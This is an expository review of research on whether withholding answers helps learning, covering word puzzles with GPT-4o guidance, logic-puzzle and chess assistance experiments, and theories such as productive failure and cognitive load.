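A **list of associates** might offer *bracket*, *library* and *ledge* for *shelf*; *cabin*, *fire* and *diary* for *log*; and *earth*, *bait* and *silk* for *worm*. The tutor has left out the answer, *book*, so every word on the list is wrong. *Earth*, *cabin* and *silk* are especially tempting because each makes a familiar phrase with one clue. *Library* and *diary* are more useful because both are close to *book*, but the person can't know to focus on them. The list also makes *earth* seem reasonable just when the person needs to drop it.

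A first-letter hint, shown as *b* and three dashes, rules out *earth*, *cabin* and *library* without suggesting a new word. *Bait* and *bark* still fit the hint, but the person can quickly reject both by checking them against *shelf*.

Sandkühler and Bhattacharya used hints of this kind. Their participants attempted 100 puzzles each, with up to 45 seconds per puzzle. When people reported being stuck or ran out of time, they saw either the first letter of the answer or between 60% and 75% of its letters, and had six more seconds. They then solved 39% of the puzzles, gave wrong answers to 5% and left 56% unsolved. That is a strikingly high failure rate for people who could see part of the answer, though six seconds is not long. Nobody got six extra seconds without a hint, so it is unclear how many of the 39% were due to the letters. Sandkühler and Bhattacharya also do not report separate results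 for the two hint sizes.

Letter hints also changed how solving felt. Most solutions found without a hint felt sudden and involved little conscious rethinking of the problem. After a hint, people reported a lot of rethinking for 84% of their correct solutions.

How much a **category** hint helps depends on the size of the category. "It's a household object" would rule out *earth* but leave hundreds of possibilities. "It's made of paper" leaves few, and lets the person search from *paper* instead of going back to *worm*. But a category narrow enough to be useful is close to a definition of the answer.

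**Confirming one link** is the hardest thing for a tutor to do well. In many problems, a tutor can reveal one correct step and leave others to find. Here the same word makes all three links, so revealing *bookshelf* gives away the whole answer. The tutor can only confirm what the person suggests. If the person says *earth*, then "Yes, earthworm is a word" is true but encourages them to keep thinking about *earth*. A better reply is "That works with *worm* but not with *shelf*, so drop it." This helps the person check a guess, which most people can already do themselves.

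### The trouble with lists

Lists of associates have another problem. The solution is by definition an associate of all three clues, so if a tutor wrote out everything that goes with each clue, the solution would appear in all three lists, and anyone could find it by looking for the repeated word. If the tutor removed it, the lists would contain only wrong candidates, which are the kind of words that cause fixation.

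The sample guidance that Kumar and colleagues published mostly fits the second description. The three messages contain 45 associated words in nine lists. If the lists were complete, each would include the solution, but only one does, where *snow* was leaked.

The instruction not to give the solution may not be the reason a list omitted it. With only five words per list, *band*, for example, might not come to mind soon enough to be listed for *wagon*. The lists were therefore incomplete, and they were not carefully censored.

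A censored list can still contain a useful word. *Elastic*, which GPT-4o listed for *rubber*, could lead someone to *elastic band* and so to the answer. But other words lead away from the answer. *Sleep* and *nightmare*, listed for *dream*, suggest *night* at least as readily as *day*, and *night* goes well with *light*. Someone who thinks of *night* then has a strong wrong candidate that is on neither list.

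Even words that don't mislead the solver take time to check. Comparing each of 15 words with the two clues it didn't come from takes 30 checks, and the solver has less than a minute for them after reading the message.

None of this shows that the lists made the practice puzzles harder. In their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues compared scores on the unassisted test, not on the practice puzzles.

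### Penguins and journalists

Lists of words do help people with some tasks. In *Learning interactions to boost human creativity with bandits and GPT-4*, Vartanian, Chuang and colleagues (2023) asked students to list as many properties as they could of a penguin (such as "has feathers") and of a journalist. People know far more properties than they can list before running out of ideas. Each student spent 20 minutes on each concept, and for one of the two could press a button at any time to see five hint words.

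Three programs generated the hints. The first suggested words close in meaning to something the student had already written, so *penguin* might lead to *dolphin*, *mammals*, *species*, *ships* and *whaling*. The second picked words at random, favoring common ones. The third chose words as far as possible in meaning from everything so far, so a student describing a journalist might see *reservoirs*.

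A multi-armed bandit algorithm chose which program to use. It chose repeatedly among the programs and gradually favoured those that had succeeded. A program succeeded if the student came up with at least one new property after the hint.

The 36 students in the analysis listed a median of 34 properties with hints and 26.5 without. They also used more distinct words, 57 compared with 42, so they were not just rephrasing earlier ideas. The first five or so properties they wrote after each hint were closer in meaning to the hint words than usual. By the end, the bandit gave an average weight of 0.40 to the program for words close to the student's own, compared with 0.31 for random words and 0.29 for distant ones.

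A penguin has hundreds of properties, whereas a remote associates problem has only one right answer. If *whaling* doesn't help, *ships* might still suggest that penguins live near the sea, and the student loses only a few seconds. In a remote associates problem, a suggestion that leads to a good association still fails unless that association is the answer.

But hints don't always help, even when a task has many acceptable answers. The Alternate Uses Test has many, and GPT-4o's brainstorming questions did not make people's ideas more original. Timing may also matter. The students listing properties asked for hints when they wanted them and could ignore a bad set and request another, whereas GPT-4o's messages began five seconds into every task. The favoured hints also depended on what the student had written, which is impossible with prewritten messages.

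Some of the improvement may also come from copying, since the instructions allowed students to type in hint words that were relevant properties. Vartanian and colleagues measured what people could do with hints and did not include a separate unassisted test afterwards. However, about half the students had the session with hints first and then worked without them. The benefit of hints did not clearly depend on the order of the sessions, which is mildly reassuring, but 36 people are too few to rule out a harmful after-effect.

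### What could carry over to the next puzzle?

Fixation probably doesn't explain the low test scores of people who had received GPT-4o's guidance, because the test used new puzzles, not the ones that came with lists. *Volcano* and *pine* may distract someone who is looking for a word to go with *cone*, but they are unlikely to block the answer to a puzzle with three different clues.

Fixation also tends to weaken over time. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, gave people misleading clues and later retested them on the problems they had failed. People solved more of these after a delay, and the delay helped more when the problem appeared in a new context. In the experiment with GPT-4o, participants played Snake for a minute between the lists and the test.

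Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance contained too much information and so disrupted the moment of insight. This explanation, too, applies more naturally to the current puzzle than to the next one. They did not ask participants whether solutions came to them suddenly, so there is no direct evidence for or against it.

The experiments on pairs of people also suggest that fixation is not the only problem. In the second experiment of *Does collaboration improve or impede finding remote associations?*, partners could see each other's attempts but could not talk. They still did worse than people working in parallel, but there was no longer any evidence that their ideas had become fixated. Seeing someone else's suggestions may therefore impair performance in another way, perhaps by interrupting a person's own search. But the impairment again occurred during shared work, not afterwards.

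A habit of searching could carry over from one puzzle to the next. After three messages from GPT-4o, people may have kept looking for words similar in meaning to the clues. Tiredness or waiting for help that no longer came would also carry over, but all of these explanations are conjectures.

The wrong answers people typed in the test could help show whether they had picked up the habit from the lists or were just tired. People with the habit would tend to offer near-synonyms of a single clue, while tired people would more often leave the box empty or type anything to finish. Kumar and colleagues report how often people answered correctly, but not what their wrong answers were.

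## Does partial help work better than full answers in logic puzzles and chess?

Partial help is hard to give on a remote associates problem, because the answer is a single word that links to all three given words. Logic puzzles and chess games have many steps, so an assistant can reveal one step and leave the rest to the person. In two experiments with logic puzzles, people who could get one small piece of the answer at a time seemed to improve less than people who worked alone, though the evidence is weak. In a chess experiment, naming the best move helped players most on that move, but they played the moves that followed better when the assistant had told them only that the position was important.

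Only the chess experiment compares partial help with a full answer. The logic-puzzle experiments used a simulated assistant instead of a language model. It always had the correct solution and revealed part of it on request, so it could not explain anything or respond to what a person had tried.

### Six objects in a row

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 adults in the US, all with a university degree, to put six objects in order under five constraints. An invented puzzle of this kind, with objects A to F, might have these constraints:

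- C is third.
- A comes immediately before C.
- B comes somewhere before A.
- D comes immediately before E.
- F is last.

If C is third, A is second, which leaves only first place for B. With F in last place, D and E must be fourth and fifth. The order is B, A, C, D, E, F.

Participants had two attempts at each puzzle. After the first, they learned how many objects were in the right place, but not which ones. They saw the correct order before moving on. Some objects also had markings that tended to go with a particular position, so anyone who noticed the pattern had a shortcut.

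The experiment began and ended with about eight minutes of unaided puzzles. In the twenty minutes between, two of the three groups had a button that revealed the position of one randomly chosen object, while the control group had no button. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in this phase. Each press cost one of the groups with the button 0.1 points (1.5 cents) and the other 0.18 points (2.7 cents).

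Revealing the position of one of six objects is a hint, since it cuts the number of possible orders from 720 to 120. But it gives part of the solution without the reasoning, so someone who learns that D is fourth still doesn't know how to work that out.

People could also get the full answer by requesting help repeatedly, much like clicking through to a bottom-out hint. If each request reveals a new object, five requests settle the whole order, leaving a profit of half a point at the low price and a tenth of a point at the high one. Few people can have done this often at the low price, because that group averaged fewer than seven requests in the whole twenty minutes.

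### Smaller gains with cheaper help

Wu and colleagues scored people by the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. The table shows how much each group improved between the first and last phases, when nobody had help.

| Group | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute | Time per puzzle in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (42 people) | none | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
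| Expensive help (39 people) | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help (43 people) | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The gains shrink as help gets cheaper, as expected if help interferes with learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues compared cheap help with no help using a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. The p-value was still just under 0.10, and a two-sided test would give about 0.2. The gain was about 0.28 SD lower with cheap help than with no help. That difference is close in size to the one between guidance and no help on word puzzles, but the interval runs from 0.71 SD lower to 0.15 SD higher.

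The price may not have changed how often people asked. The test comparing 6.67 requests with 3.33 was also one-sided, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

The solving times are better evidence. In the last phase, people who had received cheap help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the control group (p = 0.01), with similar accuracy. The group with expensive help was slightly faster than the control group, which is odd given its smaller gain. A few very quick people can raise a group's average rate without changing its average time much, so the difference between 1.95 and 1.66 may mean nothing.

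Of the 82 participants with a help button, 33 never used it. The 42 others who never asked for help were in the control group. If having an unused button does no harm, the effect on people who used it would be larger than the effect shown in the table.

People who asked for help scored lower in the last phase than people who did not (3.42 correct objects per minute compared with 3.86), but they had chosen to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. Scores from the middle phase, when the help button was available, also made the people who asked look better than they later proved to be. When Wu and colleagues used those scores to predict last-phase scores, they overestimated the people who had asked by 0.22 on average and underestimated everyone else by 0.15.

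### How long people worked before asking

Two people can each press the button once but at very different times, one on seeing the puzzle and the other after a minute and a half of trying. To measure this difference, Wu and colleagues calculated each person's solo share, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person spends working before asking for help, averaged over all the puzzles in the middle phase. Someone who asks after 30 seconds of a 100-second puzzle has a solo share of 0.3 for it. A puzzle finished without help counts as 1.

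They then estimated how solo share related to improvement. Accuracy and speed are both imperfect signs of how good someone is at these puzzles, so the model treats them as noisy measurements of a hidden quantity, latent ability, written θ:

- accuracy = average accuracy + θ + noise
- log of solving time = average log time − θ + noise

Each person has one value of θ for the first phase (θ₁) and another for the last (θ₃). The difference between them, δ, is the change in skill, and the model relates it to where the person started and how much they worked alone:

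- θ₃ = θ₁ + δ
- δ = α₀ + α₁ × θ₁ + α₂ × solo share + noise

All the measures are in SD units. The expected improvement for someone with average initial ability and average solo share (α₀) was 0.668. The coefficient for initial ability was −0.531, meaning that people who started out weaker improved more. The coefficient for solo share was 0.125, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability under the model) of 0.002 to 0.246. A person whose solo share was one SD above average would improve by about a fifth more than an average person. By the researchers' conversion, one extra minute of independent work out of the twenty was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solving.

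When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost zero (0.0004, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124). They conclude that the amount of independent reasoning people keep up matters, not how often they ask.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The interval for requests includes a harmful effect about as large as the benefit the researchers found for solo share. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and it includes zero when they also account for which group people were in (0.114, from −0.017 to 0.245). Solo share predicted the scores of people left out of the fitting slightly better than requests did, but the researchers describe the differences between the models as modest.

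Wu and colleagues randomized the price of help but not solo share. People who learn the puzzles quickly need less help, so fast learning could produce a high solo share just as easily as a high solo share could produce fast learning. The model adjusts for people's initial ability but not for how quickly they learned as they went. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient is an association, not a causal effect.

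Solo share is also a rather crude measure of thinking because it stops counting at the first request. Someone who asks for one position after five seconds and then spends two minutes deducing the other five scores near zero, even though they may have used the hint exactly as a tutor would want.

### One position or three

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, varied how much the assistant revealed. It gave 132 people similar puzzles in the same three phases. People with access to help could ask for it once per puzzle, and they lost 0.2 points if they asked and then solved the puzzle. The help showed one group the position of one object and another group the positions of three. Knowing three positions leaves only six possible orders, so the second group was nearly given the answer.

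The smaller hint did not improve people's scores while they had it, and in the last phase they did worse than the control group (p = 0.08, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD). The larger hint raised scores while it was available, although that result is also significant only at the 0.10 level. Afterwards, the people who had received the larger hint did about as well as the control group on average.

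Wu and colleagues suggest that revealing a single position interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much simpler. Sometimes the hint added no information because one of the constraints had already given that position, as if the hint for the invented puzzle above were that C is third. People rated the small hint less helpful than the large one (3.44 out of 5 compared with 4.00), but they still asked for it on 22% of puzzles.

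This resembles the result for word puzzles, where seeing the whole answer did no clear harm and vague guidance did. In both cases people paid for the help in time and attention, and the least informative help gave them the least in return. A larger hint is not always safer, though. The average for the three-position group may hide opposite effects on different people:

| Last-phase score (correct objects per minute) | Weaker half at the start | Stronger half at the start |
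|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.36 | 4.82 |
| Three positions per request | 2.63 | 5.19 |

The gap between the weaker and stronger halves is 1.46 without help and 2.56 with it. Among those who had help, weaker solvers asked for it on 37% of puzzles and stronger ones on 22%, and the weaker solvers also asked sooner. They were also slightly more likely to say they had found a strategy. Wu and colleagues interpret this as help widening the gap in ability, and they may be right. But they tested each gap separately and don't report testing whether the two gaps differ. Each figure in the table comes from only about 20 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

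They also grouped people by how much help they had used. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, later took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.15 objects correctly. People with similar first-phase scores who had never asked for help took 78 seconds and placed 4.99. Light users did about as well as their own matched group, or slightly better. These differences are much larger than those between the randomly assigned groups, which is a reason to be suspicious of them, since people matched on only eight minutes of puzzles could still differ in motivation or in how fast they learn.

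The later paper recommends tools that encourage a first attempt, delay help, prompt reflection or give partial hints. The first three fit its findings on solo share. Partial hints are harder to justify, because the button gave people partial hints in both experiments, and the smallest hints did worst.

### "Play this move" or "think here"

A chess assistant can help without revealing any part of the solution. Stefanos Poulidis, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025) and describe the experiment in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with master titles, played full games.

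In some games, players received an action signal, a direct answer that showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, they received an attention signal, a very sparse form of guidance that marked the same kind of moment as important without recommending a move. In the remaining games, they had no help.

Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals improved the immediate decision most, but on the moves that followed, without signals, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to players putting in less effort and losing their train of thought. One participant's comment fits that explanation: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

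Attention signals made players slow down. They chose a better move than they would have without help, though not as good as the one an action signal would have given them, and they also played better in the following moves. Experts got over 70% as much benefit from attention signals as from action signals. Novices benefited less, presumably because knowing that a position contains a strong move doesn't help much if you can't find it.

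Telling weaker players the move also has limits, because they have to accept it. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, another experiment with chess players, good advice did not close the gap between weak and strong players. Players ignored too much of it, and the weaker ones lost more by sticking with their own first idea.

The chess experiment measured what happened later in the same game, so it has no unassisted test in the usual sense. It shows that being told a move can make the next few moves worse, but not that anyone became a weaker player. There is some evidence on longer periods from chess clubs, where students who could ask an AI tutor for help on demand improved by 30% over three months, compared with 64% for those who got only controlled, automatic help, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

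The logic puzzles also differed in letting people decide when to ask for help, though this may not affect performance much. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and an assistant that could make several moves for them. People did about equally well whether they pressed a button for help or received it automatically after a period of inactivity that they had set, but they had a better opinion of the assistant when the help was automatic.

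### A good move that is hard to follow up

Laziness is one possible reason people play worse after an action signal. Another is that a chess engine picks the move that is best if followed by perfect play, which human players don't manage. Its choice may lead to a complicated position that only an engine could handle.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, built an assistant to avoid this problem. They trained models on a large collection of online games to predict what players at a given level would do and how their games would end, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. When the assistant can step in only once, the benefit of suggesting a move is:

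benefit = expected result if the player makes this move and then plays as usual − expected result if the player chooses alone

Suppose one chess move scores 0.9 on average with perfect play afterwards, but only 0.5 when a typical club player continues the game. A quieter move scores 0.7 with perfect play and 0.6 with the club player. An engine recommends the first move, while this assistant recommends the second.

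In a trial with 20 players and 600 games, low- and mid-skilled players got better results with the adapted advice than with the engine's, and highly skilled players did about equally well with both. So at least part of the disadvantage of a direct answer in chess could come from which answer the assistant gives. A player who has seen only an attention signal chooses a move they understand and is more likely to know what to do next.

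The two explanations call for different remedies. If players stop thinking, the assistant should withhold the move. If they end up in positions they can't handle, it could keep naming moves but choose ones that lead to easier positions. An experiment could separate the explanations by starting two groups of players from the same position, just after a critical move. One group would have been told the move, and the other would have studied the position before it was played. If the resulting position is the whole problem, both groups should struggle equally.

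### What word puzzles lack

An attention signal would be useless for a word puzzle such as *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, because everyone already knows that it has a solution and that they should be looking for it. The same is true of the ordering puzzles, which always have exactly one answer. A chess player doesn't know whether the current position contains a winning move or is one of dozens where any sensible move will do, so the signal adds information, but the player still has to find the move.

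Logic puzzles, word puzzles and chess differ in how far a person can get alone. In a logic puzzle, someone who has worked out that C is third and A is second can check both placements against the constraints and build on them without a tutor. A tutor could point to the constraint that matters next and leave the deduction to the person, but neither logic-puzzle experiment tried this kind of hint. A word puzzle has no equivalent of getting two places right. Chess is in between, since players can calculate a few moves ahead but often cannot confirm that a plan is sound until much later.

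The ordering puzzles also gave people something to learn. Participants who never asked for help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects per minute in under an hour, by getting quicker at combining constraints and perhaps by noticing the markings. Help that replaces some of that practice could plausibly slow the improvement. This explanation does not fit the word puzzles well, because they gave people little to learn, so the losses in the two tasks may have different causes despite being similar in size.

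Feedback is the other large difference. The control group got none on the word puzzles, but in the ordering puzzles everyone saw the correct order afterwards, whatever help they had used. A group that saw the full order at the start of each puzzle would get the same information as the control group, but before trying the puzzle instead of after. Neither logic-puzzle experiment included such a group, so they don't show whether revealing one position is better or worse for learning than revealing all six.

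## What do theories of learning predict about withholding answers?

Educators have long disagreed about whether to show students a solution before or after they try a problem. Theories of learning predict that withholding the answer helps people who know enough to find it, but that beginners usually do better if someone shows them how. The main exception is that beginners can also learn from trying and failing, if someone then teaches them the solution.

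Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied computer tutors for mathematics, coined the term "assistance dilemma" in 2007 for the choice between giving students information and withholding it. According to Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning*, giving information reduces errors but may also reduce learning, while withholding it makes students struggle, which may be productive.

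Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. A tutor can point out that x + 2 must be 7, so x is 5. This takes ten seconds and leaves little room for error, but a student who could have divided both sides by 3 loses a chance to practise. Without the tutor's explanation, a student who has never solved an equation might guess 1, then 4, then 5, and still have no method for an equation whose solution is 5.37.

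LearnLab's glossary entry *Assistance dilemma* calls the dilemma a central battleground of the "education wars" and argues that neither side will prove simply right. The best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows. That is sensible, but it can explain any result after the fact, since one can always say that hints failed because they gave too much help or too little. The theories are useful only if they specify when each kind of help should work.

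### Producing *fast* from *rapid*

People remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave students a word, a rule and the first letter of a second word, which the students had to produce. With the synonym rule, for example, *rapid* and *f* lead to *fast*. For comparison, students read the complete pair. They said both words aloud in both conditions, so producing a word did not involve more talking.

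In the last of the five experiments, students went through 66 pairs of rhyming words five times, with a test after each round. They produced the second word in half the pairs and read it in the others. Given the first word as a cue, they recalled 68% of the second words they had produced and 61% of those they had read.

The true gap may be smaller than 7 points. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that the effect looks larger when the same person produces some words and reads others, partly because the two kinds of word then compete for attention. But Slamecka and Graf also found an effect in their first experiment, which used separate groups.

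Two features of the rhyming experiment matter for tutoring. Students got only about one rhyme in 400 wrong, so the experiment shows the benefit of producing an answer, not of searching for one without success. The test also covered the same words they had practised, whereas remembering the answer to one remote associates problem does not help with the next.

*A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* extends the effect from familiar words to multiplication and to learning made-up names for common objects. Multiplication is closer than vocabulary to what students ask chatbots about, but remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 is still different from applying a method to a new problem.

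### Useful difficulties and useless ones

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make practice harder but improve what people can do later. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) explains their benefit using two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well established it is. Scores during practice depend only on retrieval strength. Practice adds little storage strength when the material is already easy to retrieve, so some forgetting makes the next attempt more valuable.

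Their most striking example is an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, who taught people formulas for the volumes of solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, while others practised the kinds mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group 20%.

That large difference came from the order of the problems, not from withholding answers. Bjork and Bjork connect problem order to withholding answers through the generation effect, arguing that people who look up something they could have produced lose "a powerful learning opportunity". If people lack the knowledge or skill to respond successfully, the argument doesn't apply and the difficulty is undesirable.

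Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, adds that success depends on the cues available as well as on prior knowledge. A hint is a cue, so it can make success more likely. A student who cannot start 3(x + 2) = 21 might manage it after hearing "What must the bracket equal?", and would still do the rest alone. By this reasoning, a hint that doesn't make success more likely only adds reading. GPT-4o's lists for *dream*, *light* and *break* may well have been hints of that kind.

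Learners may not always need to succeed, however. Bjork and Bjork also cite experiments in which taking a test made later study more effective, even though the researchers had made sure that people would get the answers wrong.

### Six wrong ways to find the most consistent footballer

Productive failure takes this further by giving students a problem they will almost certainly fail to solve, then teaching them the solution. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had not yet learned about standard deviation. Each class had four 50-minute lessons with the same teacher.

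In the productive-failure classes, students spent two lessons in groups of three with a table of the goals three footballers scored over 20 years. They had to invent a way to measure which player was the most consistent, and the teacher gave no help with the mathematics. The groups came up with a mean of six methods each, using averages, graphs and differences between years, but none invented the standard deviation. In the third lesson, the teacher compared their methods and then worked through the standard deviation. The other classes learned the standard deviation first and tackled the football problem later.

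On a test the next day, the students who had failed first did significantly better on questions about why the formula works and on a related topic they hadn't been taught. They were no worse at calculating standard deviations. Groups that had produced more methods also learned more, though this may be partly because their students were more able or tried harder.

Whole classes took one approach or the other, so the classes may have differed to begin with. In two later studies, reported in *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, Kapur assigned students at random and again found better understanding and transfer, with no clear disadvantage in procedural skill. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for attempting problems before instruction.

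This is good evidence for withholding the solution temporarily, but it doesn't support a tutor that never gives the solution. The teacher in Kapur's experiments always explained the full solution afterwards, and Kapur expects students to learn little from exploring a problem without any later teaching.

It isn't good evidence for hints either. Another of Kapur's studies compared three classes, with 109 seventh-grade students in total. One class was taught directly, one attempted the problem unaided before instruction, and one attempted it first with hints, clarifications and questions from the teacher. The unaided class did best on the test. The class with hints did only slightly better than the one taught directly, and that difference could have been due to chance.

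The study used only one class per method, so a single unusual class could have produced that ranking. In a similar comparison in 2013, Loibl and Rummel found that prompts improved students' attempts but made no significant difference to what they learned. Kapur calls this a replication, but finding no difference is a weaker result than finding that hints do worse. Still, in both studies, hints added no measurable benefit to an attempt followed by a full explanation.

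### The case for showing

Cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller, is based on the limits of working memory. People can keep only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, but can handle far more when the material is familiar. A beginner solving 3(x + 2) = 21 by guessing has to remember the equation, the numbers already tried and whether each was too high or too low. That leaves little capacity to notice that dividing by 3 would work for every equation of this form.

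A worked example shows each step of a solution, so students don't have to search for it themselves. Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this in algebra in 1985 by giving students worked examples in place of some problems. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, which compares several kinds of teaching material, notes that many studies have since found benefits from worked examples, particularly for students with little prior knowledge.

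A bare answer such as "x = 5" spares the student the search but, unlike a worked example, doesn't show the method, so cognitive load theory gives no reason to expect the student to learn much from it. Chatbots usually include the steps, so their direct answers are closer to worked examples. Remote associates problems are an exception because they have hardly any steps to show.

The best-known argument for showing people the solution is *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, which Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark published in 2006. They argued that controlled experiments almost uniformly support telling people who are learning new material "what to do and how to do it". They use "guidance" for any instructional help, including a full solution. They were criticizing discovery learning and related methods, rather than hints, because they thought those methods left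 students too much to work out for themselves.

Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that two of those methods, problem-based and inquiry learning, give students a great deal of support and don't count as minimal guidance. Kapur makes a different objection, that experiments show direct instruction beats unaided discovery but don't rule out a third method that beats both. He cites a 1957 experiment by Kittel in which people had to find the rule for excluding a word from a set. One group had no help, another had a hint, and another was told the rule at the start. The group with the hint did best on both retention and transfer.

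Kapur also objects that a failed attempt may be useless by itself but still prepare students for an explanation. Testing this claim requires comparing instruction alone with instruction that follows an attempt, as his experiments do. He adds that material is rarely completely new to a student. Students who have never heard of standard deviation still have ideas about what makes a footballer consistent, and these ideas reduce the load on working memory.

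These objections are convincing against a rule that teachers should always explain first, but weaker against the claim that beginners need a full explanation at some point. Kapur accepts that claim, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen before the explanation.

### When the better method changes

The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help which benefits beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found in 2001 that solving problems became better than studying worked examples once trainees had gained experience. Cognitive load theory explains this as redundancy. Someone who already knows how to remove a bracket gains nothing from reading the steps, but still has to read them and match them to the method they know.

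This predicts that a tutor should show more at first and withhold more later, as in scaffolding. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a programming tutor that allows more revealing help when a student's record shows weak mastery of a topic, and less revealing help when mastery is high. Pisan tested it on simulated students, so we don't yet know whether the rule improves learning.

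The evidence for a reversal is mixed. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* found no sign that different materials suited students with high and low prior knowledge. Kapur and Katerine Bielaczyc also found that students of high, medium and low mathematical ability all learned more when they attempted problems before instruction. General ability is not the same as knowledge of a topic, and none of these students had learned the method beforehand, but the result still contradicts a simple rule of showing beginners the solution first.

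In the chess experiment, attention signals helped experts more than novices, which fits expertise reversal. The logic puzzle results weakly suggest the opposite, but revealing positions tests the theory poorly because it leaves out the worked steps.

Showing everything at once can also fail with complete beginners. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and asking the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A long demonstration may itself overload working memory, and learners can't look back at it as they can at a page of algebra.

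### Students who clicked to the last hint

Hint sequences in older computer tutors combined both approaches by withholding the answer until the last, or "bottom-out", hint. Some students clicked straight through to it. Researchers called this hint abuse and often treated it as gaming the system. According to LearnLab's *Clicking through hints*, these students typically studied the bottom-out hint for a while before following it.

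Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argued that some of these students were using the last hint as a worked example. They analysed records from a geometry tutor and estimated how long each student spent thinking about such hints. The estimate combined the time before the student entered the answer, minus about a second for typing, with any extra time on the next step. If a student takes 12 seconds to enter the answer, and then 9 seconds on a step that would normally take 6, the estimate is:

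hint time = (12 − 1) + (9 − 6) = 14 seconds

They used each student's median times so that long breaks would not distort the result. One recorded pause lasted more than 25 minutes.

Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, hint time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gains, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for total time spent on the tutor was only 0.23. In a second group of 19 students, who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation between hint time and learning gains was 0.41. Hint time was almost unrelated to scores before the lessons, so it did not simply reflect how much geometry students already knew.

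The groups are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.02 to 0.77 for the first correlation and from −0.05 to 0.73 for the second. Shih and colleagues report both as significant, but the second reaches the usual threshold only with a one-sided test. More conscientious students might also spend longer on hints and learn more for other reasons. The study makes it plausible that people can learn from a final answer if they stop to work out why it is right, but it doesn't show that they learn more from it than from a vaguer hint, because nobody assigned students to one or the other.

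### What to expect from later experiments

The type of task matters as well as the person. Chen draws on a framework by Koedinger and colleagues, in which routine knowledge benefits from practice, while knowledge that requires understanding benefits more from activities such as explaining one's reasoning. Three minutes of word puzzles teach little of either, so these theories predict little difference between kinds of help on later puzzles. They do not easily explain the loss after GPT-4o's guidance.

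The table gives the predictions for scores on a later unassisted test. The prediction about attempting a new concept before seeing an explanation has the most direct support from classroom experiments.

| What the person knows | Task | Attempt first? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to find the solution | New method | No | Worked steps beat hints or questions |
| Too little to find the solution | New concept | Yes, followed by a full explanation | Better understanding and transfer than from explanation alone, with little added by hints during the attempt |
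| Too little to find the solution | New method or concept | Yes, but no explanation follows | Worse than seeing worked steps |
| Enough to find the solution, perhaps with a hint | Practice of a familiar method | Yes | Withholding beats showing |
| Enough to attempt it | Puzzle whose answer is no use on the next one | Either | Little difference |

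## Does withholding answers protect learning in mathematics and programming practice?

Theories of learning predict that students who know enough to use a method gain more from using it than from seeing the solution. Students practising maths at school are often close to this position, because a teacher has just explained the method. In a large experiment in Turkey, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam that followed than students who had only books and notes. Students whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as those with books, so the hints prevented the loss without improving scores. A programming experiment in Munich found no clear difference in learning between students given hints, unrestricted AI or no AI.

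Neither experiment isolates withholding. In both, the tutor that gave hints also had information about the problem that the ordinary chatbot lacked.

### Four maths lessons in Turkey

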